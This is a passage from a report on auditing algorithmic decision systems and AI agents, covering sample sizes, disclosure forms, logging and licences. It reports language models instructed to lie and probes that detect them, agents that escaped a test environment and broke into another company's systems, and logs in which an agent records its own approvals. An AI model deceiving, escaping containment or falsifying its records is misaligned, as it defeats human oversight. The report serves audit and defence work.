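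| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | Queries and probe size | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

In the fairness task, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Using larger probes cut it by 2 to 10 points, while more access to the model cut it by only 1 to 3.

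This makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers. Suppose an auditor sends *n* queries, half about each group, and about half of the answers for each group are yes. The standard error of the estimated gap is then 1/√*n*, which is 10 percentage points for 100 queries and 1 point for 10,000. An auditor who can send thousands of queries hardly needs the model's internals to estimate the gap. Goyal and colleagues used 10,000 test cases to calculate each classifier's true gap.

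In the manipulation task, the auditor asks about one person and the developer returns the model's answer for someone else, who gets the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the measure used for the sepsis alerts. Probes given only the yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.5, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. These gains bring the AUROC with full access to about 0.69, averaged over all the amounts of data and probe sizes. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

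These figures depend on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes for whom the model's confidence was about the same as for the real person. When they instead used the most similar person with the opposite result, the model's confidence was usually low for the substitute, and the raw score alone revealed the cheating almost every time.

The lying task used an existing set of transcripts in which language models had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The questions were simple, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. The probes saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. With 3,000 replies and the largest probe, the average AUROC was 0.86 from the text alone, 0.98 with word probabilities and one hidden layer, and 0.99 with all six layers tested. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035.

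### When one resource can replace another

Two resources are substitutes if an auditor can make up for having less of one by using more of the other. Goyal and colleagues show this with level curves, each of which joins the combinations that give equally good audits. If 3,000 replies without hidden layers and 100 replies with one hidden layer were on the same curve, an auditor could accept either.

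Their results for the largest probe show how much this trade varies:

| Language model | AUROC with 3,000 replies and word probabilities, no hidden layers | AUROC with 100 replies and one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Gemma | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Having thirty times as many replies more than made up for the missing layer with Mistral, just made up for it with Gemma, and fell far short with Qwen. A regulator who used one model to work out how many extra replies make up for a missing layer could therefore set the wrong access rule for another.

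The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. On average, training on more replies made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse at spotting new kinds of lies, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the kind they were trained on.

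Access to the model's internals helped most when the researchers already knew what a lie looked like, but an auditor rarely starts with thousands of labelled examples of the failure they are looking for.

### Queries about people and records of what happened to them

It's hard to apply these results directly to hospitals and welfare offices. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and learned from artificial data, and many deployed scoring systems don't have hidden layers. France's benefits model was a formula with 33 inputs, and Rotterdam's was a set of decision trees.

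A bigger difference is that the "data" in the three tasks didn't include records of what later happened to people. Goyal and colleagues write that their method could be extended to deployment logs and documentation, but they didn't test it on either.

More queries show how a model scores people, but they can't show that its target is wrong. The two hospitals described at the start had patients with identical costs but different numbers of chronic conditions. If both hospitals trained a cost model on the same inputs in the same way, they would get the same model. Even with unlimited queries and access to every weight, an auditor couldn't tell from the model which hospital was failing its patients, but could tell from a nurse's count of their chronic conditions.

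For detecting a proxy failure, records with an independent outcome are worth more than any level of access to the model, though access can still provide a clue. If the training code shows that the model predicts spending, an auditor can ask whether spending is a fair measure of need. Model access is also the best way to test whether changing one trait changes a person's score, as in the Rotterdam tests. Access to a model's internals may become more useful as agencies give work to language models that can mislead the people they deal with.

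### Proving that a fairer model exists

Some legal cases require outsiders to show more than a gap between groups. In an American disparate impact case about hiring, the employer can defend a practice by showing that it serves a business need. The claimant must then show that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need equally well without undue hardship.

A claimant could show that a better model exists by training one, but few claimants have the data or computing power. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen et al., 2025) proposes a way to prove that a better model exists without building it. The method starts from the lowest prediction error that a model of a given size can reach for each size of fairness gap. These points form a curve called the Pareto frontier. If the employer's model is well above the curve, the employer could have had a smaller gap without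 losing accuracy.

Their formula for the curve has this form:

lowest error at gap Δ = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + h(Δ).

N is the model's size, D is the number of training records, and h is a curve whose shape depends on three more constants. A larger model or more training data lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. A claimant can therefore estimate the constants from small models, then plug in the N and D of the employer's model. Estimating all seven constants takes at least seven small models.

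Suppose the formula predicts that a model as large as the employer's could reach an error of 0.40 with a gap of 15 percentage points, or 0.41 with a gap of 5. If the employer's model has an error of 0.43 and a gap of 15 percentage points, a fairer and more accurate alternative should exist. The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of N and D, but does not need to see the model.

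So far Cen and colleagues have tested this only on data for 10,000 made-up people. They trained about 300 models to draw each curve, far more than seven, and varied the size of the models but not the amount of data. Several sets of constants fitted the results well, and these could give different predictions for a much larger model.

Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because the models a claimant finds by trial and error will be worse than the best possible ones. But they suggest that a claimant might choose a fitted curve that lies below every observed point. That would make the employer's model look worse, and a defendant would certainly object. Cen and colleagues accept that a court may not consider the estimate sufficient proof, but hope it could at least support a request for more data or access.

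The method also measures error against the recorded label, so it can find a fairer way to predict that label but can't show that a different one would be a better target. In the health-cost study, the model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding the most expensive patients than the model trained on cost. A hospital could have used that difference to reject the fairer model as less accurate.

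### What vendors tell public agencies

A claimant using this method needs the defendant to reveal basic facts about the model and its training data. Public agencies often don't have these facts about the systems they buy. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form of 23 open questions that a coalition of American state and local governments asks AI vendors to fill in. They scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from vendors and agencies.

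The vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. But 22 of the 39 forms got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms included no performance results, although 18 of those named a measure. One vendor reported only "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so nobody could repeat their tests.

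The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable list, and several vendors saw them as a way to attract customers. Some officials cared more about what a product could do than how it worked. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms are more useful for starting a conversation than as evidence. Many of the products they describe are chatbots and office tools, so vendors of benefit or credit scoring systems might answer differently.

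Freedom-of-information requests are limited too, because an agency can't release a document it never received. Before it signs a contract, an agency has the most power to demand test results. If it also secured the right to share them, outsiders could later request them.

### Who audits whole systems

A model is one part of a deployed system, which also includes the data fed into it and the staff who act on its output. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched 4,259 documents for audits of how such parts work together and found 58. One of these audits examined how social workers adjusted their own risk ratings relative to an algorithm's scores, which access to the algorithm's internals could not reveal.

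Nearly 75% of the 58 documents take an internal approach, which Davis and colleagues link to limited access to datasets, model details and ways to fix problems. This is a share of the literature they found in late 2024, not of all audits carried out. It is also only a rough guide to who does the auditing, because about two-thirds of the documents only propose or outline an audit, and more than half don't use the word "auditor".

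External auditors may still have to work on the company's terms. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could look into only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

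### When a deployer alters the evidence

A deployer might change the answers it gives an auditor. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner during emissions tests. A lender could similarly answer an auditor's queries with a fairer model than the one it uses for real applicants. It could also hand over a sample of real records selected to make its decisions look fair, a risk that Kazuto Fukuchi and colleagues studied in 2019.

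Goyal and colleagues argue that access to a model's internals makes cheating harder, because a developer would have to fake consistent values across many layers. Their experiment supports this for one kind of cheating, in which the developer supplies values from the right model but for the wrong person. They didn't test swapping the whole model. In that case, the substitute's hidden layers would match the auditor's query, so a probe for mismatches would probably find nothing.

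Other researchers have proposed checking a deployer's answers against outside sources, even imperfect ones. In lending or welfare, one source could be the scores that people obtain by requesting their own data. The auditor would enter the same people's details into the model under audit and compare the scores. If that model and the deployed one gave different scores to 5% of people, a random sample of 60 would include at least one mismatch about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The deployer must not choose the sample, and the auditor needs to know which version of the model produced each person's original score.

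Some researchers have also proposed cryptographic proofs, which would let a deployer show how it calculated a result without revealing the model or the data. These could help where trade secrets or privacy block access. But a valid calculation can still use incomplete records, so the auditor also needs to draw the sample at random from a full list of decisions.

Honest mistakes can look like tampering if nobody kept the original files, as with the Amsterdam figures that the journalists couldn't fully reproduce. A deployer can guard against this by saving a copy of the model and data and publishing a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. But the fingerprint couldn't show that the records were accurate when saved.

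## What a shared dataset would need in each sector

A saved copy of a system's records helps an auditor only if it contains the right fields. None of the deployers in the health, welfare, credit and agriculture cases released all of these fields, so the specification here is a proposal. Parts of it are established practice. For example, American and British welfare agencies have checked randomly chosen claims for decades, and American regulators already collect the mortgage applications that lenders turn down.

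### The record of one decision

*Accountability Capture* (2025) distinguishes between records from a system, which show what it did, and records about it, which cover how its deployer commissioned, built and monitored it. A shared dataset needs both, because a score is hard to interpret without knowing what the developers were trying to predict.

| Field | Test it allows | What researchers lose without it |
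|---|---|---|
| A row for everyone the system could have picked | Estimate how many cases it missed | They see only the people it picked |
| A code for each person, the same in every file | Link scores to outcomes, and study combinations such as migrant women | They have separate totals that nobody can join |
| Inputs as they stood on the day | Run the model again with one trait changed | Later corrections distort the inputs, as with Rotterdam's addresses |
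| Score, cut-off and system version | Test calibration and error rates, before and after an update | They can't tell the system's choices from the staff's |
| Staff action | Check whether staff corrected the scores | They may blame a score that staff ignored |
| Why someone checked the case, and its chance of selection | Estimate rates for the whole population | Tips and hunches distort every rate |
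| Target | Check whether the system predicted what it was meant to | A bad prediction looks the same as a bad target |
| Independent outcome | Check whether the system served its intended goal | They can't see a proxy failure |
| Group membership | Compare groups | They can't see a gap between groups |
| Dates of score, action and outcome | Check whether a warning came in time | A late alert looks like a good one |
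| Notes on who decided each label, and how | Judge whether the outcome is really independent | They may test a system against its own mistakes |

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) proposes that a single record, made when the deployer issues a decision, should be enough for people to understand that decision. The deployer's computers already hold the score, version and date at that moment, so saving them costs little. The independent outcome is expensive to record because someone has to go out and measure it.

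### Half a million entries from a Barcelona employment agency

A large dataset can still lack the fields an auditor needs. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) is an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency. The agency's staff search TalentClue, a commercial platform, for candidates, review the profiles it returns and send a shortlist to the employer. The data contain about 497,000 entries from 2017 to 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same jobseeker can appear many times.

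Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance. But staff shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, and 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men for full-time jobs. In both cases the women's rate is less than four-fifths of the men's, the threshold for possible discrimination under an American rule of thumb. A researcher with only the overall hiring totals would have missed both gaps.

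The audit couldn't explain the gaps because nobody had recorded which search terms staff used, which candidates the platform left out or why staff rejected the others. The file also had no qualifications or work experience, so the audit couldn't compare equally qualified men and women. It contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. These older workers may never have registered, staff or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records.

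Galdón-Clavell reports that 24.0% of records lack gender and 14.5% lack country of origin. Missing gender data can hide a disparity. If an agency shortlists 10% each of 380 women, 380 men and 240 people of unrecorded gender, men and women appear to do equally well. But if half of the 240 are women and all 24 people shortlisted from that group are men, the true rates are 12.4% for men and 7.6% for women. The actual difference is probably less extreme, but nobody could rule this one out from the file.

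It isn't clear what the 24% is a share of. The audit lists more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, so gender could be missing from at most about 3% of the 497,000. According to the audit, the agency forwarded 0.077% of the 242 people from outside the EU to employers, but one person out of 242 would be 0.4%. Some of these figures probably count candidates and others count entries. The notes on a shared dataset should therefore define what one row represents and list how many rows lack each field.

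### A specification for four sectors

The first and last rows of this table describe current practice. The others are proposals.

| | Welfare | Health | Credit | Agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual target | Result of a past investigation, or staff suspicion | Future cost, or a diagnosis from billing codes | Default, among people who got loans | Rainfall, or an area's estimated yield |
| Independent outcome | Full check of entitlement by staff who can't see the score | Laboratory results, a health assessment or death | Repayment by applicants the score would have rejected | Harvest weighed in new field plots |
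| Random audit sample | Current, refused and ended claims | Patients above and below the cut-off, or approved and denied requests | Small loans to some applicants just below the cut-off | Insured areas, including those with no payout or complaint |
| Most sensitive fields | Relationships, ethnicity, suspicion of fraud | Diagnoses, ethnicity, dates of care | Credit history, income, address | Field location, land ownership |
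| Who could hold the data | National statistics office | Public health-data body | Financial regulator | Agricultural research institute independent of the insurer |
| Closest existing practice | Random checks of American and British benefits | Random checks of Medicare claims | Confidential mortgage records, without repayment | Crop cuts, which people have reasons to falsify |

Medicare's claim checks show why a random sample also needs to record the right outcome. The CMS manual (2026) describes a stratified random sample, drawn separately from different types of claim. Reviewers check whether Medicare paid or denied each claim properly. A CMS fact sheet (2026) reports their estimate that 6.55% of payments by value were improper in fiscal year 2025, though some of these only lacked paperwork. The reviewers check claims against Medicare's rules, so they can't tell whether a patient got worse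 after a refusal. To find that out in Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation, an auditor could draw a random sample of refused and approved requests and follow the patients for a year.

### How many cases to check

The number of random checks depends on how common errors are and how precise the answer has to be. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with the usual 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

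*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

For a rate of 7% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.0651 / 0.0001, or about 2,500 cases. Population size hardly matters unless the population is small. A pilot like Amsterdam's, with about 1,600 applications, would need only 980 checks.

To get the same precision for a group that forms a tenth of the population, an auditor needs 2,500 cases from that group and would have to draw about 25,000 at random to find them. Oversampling, which means deliberately drawing more from the smaller group, needs far fewer cases. The auditor could pick 2,500 people at random from the group and another 2,500 from everyone else, for a total of 5,000. This works only if the deployer recorded group membership before the draw.

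If a dataset oversamples a smaller group, each row should include the person's chance of selection so that analysts can weight the results. Suppose the group makes up 10% of the population but half of the 5,000 sampled cases, and its error rate is 12%, compared with 6% for everyone else. The unweighted average is 9%, but the true overall rate is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 6%, or 6.6%.

Some audit questions need even more cases. With 2,500 checks in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between their error rates is about 1.4 percentage points. Estimates of the share of errors that a model misses are less precise, because 2,500 cases with a 7% error rate contain only about 175 errors. If the model missed half of them, the margin on that share would be more than seven percentage points.

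Existing programmes work on this scale. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope and purpose* and the rules that follow it, a large American state must check at least 2,400 households a year that receive SNAP, the national food benefit. The minimum falls to 1,020 if the state promises not to use the smaller sample as grounds for disputing its error rate. Britain's benefits department, DWP, reviewed 13,043 claims, including 3,998 for Universal Credit, according to its *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). A group making up a tenth of the Universal Credit claims would have about 400 cases, enough to estimate a 7% error rate only to within 2.5 percentage points.

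These programmes mainly estimate the share of money paid wrongly, which the US Department of Agriculture put at 10.62% for SNAP in 2025 (USDA, 2026). The formula for *n* counts cases, but a few large mistakes can change the share of money a lot, so the formula is only a rough guide to the precision of these estimates.

American states also have to check cases in which they refused, suspended or ended SNAP benefits, and the largest states must check at least 800 a year. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Reports* gives an error rate of 44.52% for these cases in fiscal year 2023. That figure includes procedural mistakes, so it isn't the share of people whom states wrongly refused, but it is a strong reason to include refusals in a welfare dataset.

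SNAP is also the best precedent for sharing the results. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control Data* contains detailed records on sampled households from 1996 onwards, including economic and demographic circumstances. To audit a risk model with these records, a state would need to add the model's score for each household and the action staff took.

### Gaps in a random sample

Even random samples leave people out. SNAP reviewers exclude households already under investigation for deliberate violations. DWP dropped 2,315 of the claims it had drawn and replaced most of them. It dropped 1,275 of the 2,315 because officials had recently acted on the claim or were about to. If a model's flag prompted that action, the sample would lose the people an auditor most wants to study. The holder should keep a row for every excluded case, with its score and the reason for dropping it.

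DWP checks its model for Universal Credit advances against a random sample of cases. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that the model was about three times as effective as the random sample at identifying fraud risk, but this doesn't show how much fraud the model misses. If the model flagged 5% of requests, for example, it would find only about one in seven of the fraudulent ones. DWP could show how much fraud the model misses by publishing the counts behind the comparison.

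### What random checks cost and whom they burden

USDA's *Information Collection Comment Request* (2026) estimates that reviewing 46,418 SNAP households takes 414,216 hours a year, or about 8.9 hours per case, including half an hour of the household's own time. At this rate, 2,500 checks would take about 13 people a year, assuming each works 1,700 hours. Reviewing 25,000 cases would take about 130 people, and the oversampled design would take 26.

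Reviews also burden people whom the agency has no reason to suspect. SNAP reviewers interview people and check their answers with others, such as employers and banks. The rules require them to respect people's privacy and dignity and to ask only about matters that affect eligibility. But a household that can cooperate and refuses loses its benefit. In Britain, DWP doesn't review people who are terminally ill, but it suspends and then ends payments to people who stop responding after its first contact.

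DWP classifies claimants who stop responding as fraudulent. This is a problem for both the data and the claimants, who may be ill, frightened or no longer in need of the money. DWP now checks the evidence of people who later reclaim Universal Credit, and removes the assumed fraud if the evidence supports them. This change alone cut its estimate of Universal Credit fraud for the previous year by £130 million. A shared dataset should record "did not respond" separately from "broke the rules".

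Random checks are still easier to justify than investigations based on an untested score, because they spread the burden evenly and can reveal a model's bias. They can also help claimants by finding underpayments. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that official mistakes left people underpaid by £1.2 billion.

An agency could make the checks less intrusive by starting with records it already holds and interviewing people only if something remains unclear. It should pay people any money it finds it owes them, and it shouldn't stop someone's benefit for missing a letter about an audit. Some people would ignore a voluntary check, so the agency would have to report how many did and how their recorded details differed from everyone else's.

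In credit, a random check means making a loan, so the lender may lose money and the borrower may end up with a debt they can't repay. In a fair trial, the lender would offer small loans to people who narrowly missed the cut-off, explain the trial to them and keep any default off their credit record. This would provide little evidence about people far below the cut-off, but lending to them at random would be hard to defend.

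### When the system is a language-model agent

A scoring model produces one number per case, but an agent may read a claimant's file, write to the claimant and change the record. An auditor needs to know what the agent did at each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, its tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a database or an email system), the results of those calls and the plans it rejected.

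| Record | What an auditor can check | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and everything the agent had read so far | What the deployer asked for | The log keeps only the final answer |
| Each tool call, with its details and the reply | What the agent did | The log shows that it searched a database, but not for what |
| Version of the model, tools and surrounding software | Whether behaviour changed after an update | The supplier changes the model without changing its name |
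| Human approvals and overrides | Who allowed the action | The agent writes its own record of approval |
| A later check of the result | Whether the agent really did the task | The only evidence is the agent's message that it has finished |

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) shows that such detailed logging is possible. It describes TRACE, a tool for experiments, which saves the full text sent to the model at each step, every tool call, and changes to files and the agent's memory. It also records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported. The agent can't see the part of TRACE that does the logging.

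*Auditable Agents* (2026) separates two measures of a log's quality. Coverage is the share of important actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct what happened. A log that records every database search but none of the search terms would score well on coverage and badly on fidelity.

To measure coverage, an auditor needs a second record that the agent does not write, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues. Suppose a welfare agency tells an agent to ask 1,000 claimants for a missing payslip. The agent logs 1,000 emails, but the mail server's log lists only 960. The server's log can't show whether the agent asked for the right document or recorded the replies correctly, so staff could pick 300 of the tasks at random and compare each claimant's file with the documents the claimant sent. If all 300 were correct, the true failure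 rate would probably be below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce at least one failure in 300 about 95% of the time.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that nobody label a task "verified" without saying who checked it, what evidence they used and how independent they were of the agent. Independence matters because a second copy of the same language model might repeat the first one's mistake.

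Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)", but deployers still have to decide how much detail to keep. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a checklist that covers whether a log holds only metadata, such as times and file sizes, or the full content. An auditor couldn't tell from metadata alone that an agent had given someone the wrong deadline.

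Logging full content creates a privacy problem, since a log may contain every personal record the agent looked up. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this makes the log a valuable target for attackers, and suggests encrypting selected fields and limiting who can read the log and for how long. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for hospital agents, includes pointers to patient records and a digital fingerprint of the information the agent saw. An auditor in a secure environment could follow the pointers to reconstruct a decision if the hospital had kept the records as they were on the day of the decision.

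### Missing outputs in research on language models

Researchers who study language models often don't release the records an auditor would need either. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) reviews research on routing, where a program chooses which language model answers a query, often to save money on easy queries. Weon and Kang drew 40 papers at random from the 125 relevant ones they found, and kept 38 after reading them.

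| Practice | Papers out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Released the models' output for each example | 0 found |
| Explained the rule for their label well enough to reproduce it | 17 |
| Checked their label against what it was meant to measure | 3 |

The sample is small, so the first result is consistent with up to about 9% of such papers releasing their outputs. Weon and Kang did find usable outputs in a few well-known datasets outside the sample.

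One of their experiments shows why the outputs matter. It compared a score based on the first 50 characters of two models' answers with a simple label, which checked whether the expected answer appeared in those same 50 characters. The AUROC was 0.70 against this label, which suggests the score is useful, but 0.51, no better than guessing, against a judgement of whether the full answers were correct. The gap mostly disappeared once both the score and the label covered at least 120 characters.

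A model's score and the label used to check it could agree because both drew on the same text, and this can happen outside language models too. If a welfare model uses a caseworker's notes and an investigator relies on the same notes to decide whether someone broke the rules, the model will look accurate even if the notes are wrong. A dataset should list the evidence behind each outcome so that researchers can check whether the system used the same evidence.

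Weon and Kang's experiment used an artificial score that nobody would deploy. Only 13 of the 38 papers clearly score model-written text, so this overlap can't affect most of the others. Still, so few papers checked their labels that nobody knows how often those labels fail.

### Licence terms

Deployers and researchers have signed many data-use agreements, but the terms in the health, credit and AI cases, even combined, would not make a good licence for audits. The middle column of this table lists proposed terms, and the last gives the closest existing term or experience.

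| Subject | Proposed term | Existing term or experience |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Users may test whether the system meets its goal and how it treats different groups | The European Health Data Space will permit the testing of algorithms |
| Publication | The deployer has 30 days to point out errors or privacy risks, but can't block or edit the findings | OpenAI could remove non-public information from an outside report on its agents |
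| Re-identification | Users may not identify or contact anyone, and must report any weakness they find | American health privacy rules ban both for users of a limited data set |
| Commercial use | Users may do paid audits and journalism, but may not use the records for marketing, lending or pricing | Nightingale forbids commercial use, while the Taiwan credit file's licence allows any use |
| Correction | The holder lists known errors, tells every user and keeps the old version | Some researchers kept misreading German Credit after a corrected version appeared |
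| Deletion | Users delete their copies when the project ends, and the holder keeps a frozen copy for five years | SNAP agencies must keep their records for three years |

The publication clause matters most for independence. A deployer may have good reason to object to a table that could identify a patient, but it could also claim confidentiality to hide an embarrassing error rate. If the deployer and the researcher disagree about a privacy risk, the body that holds the data should decide. The licence should also let a second researcher check the findings using the same frozen copy of the data.

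A complete ban on re-identification would stop researchers from comparing the shared file with the scores people get by requesting their own data. The licence could allow this comparison for people who consent in writing, with the data holder doing the matching so that the researcher learns nothing about anyone else.

A ban on all commercial use would also go too far, because it could exclude newspapers such as *Le Monde* and auditors who charge for their work. Forbidding particular uses of the records would be safer.

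Deletion is the hardest term to settle in Europe, because the deletion rule in Article 4a of the AI Act could stop a deployer from keeping ethnicity data for five years. A statistics office might be able to keep its own copy under the research exemptions in data-protection law, but the parties would need to arrange this before the audit starts. Otherwise, the holder could keep the code and the approved results, and a later researcher would have to collect the ethnicity data again.
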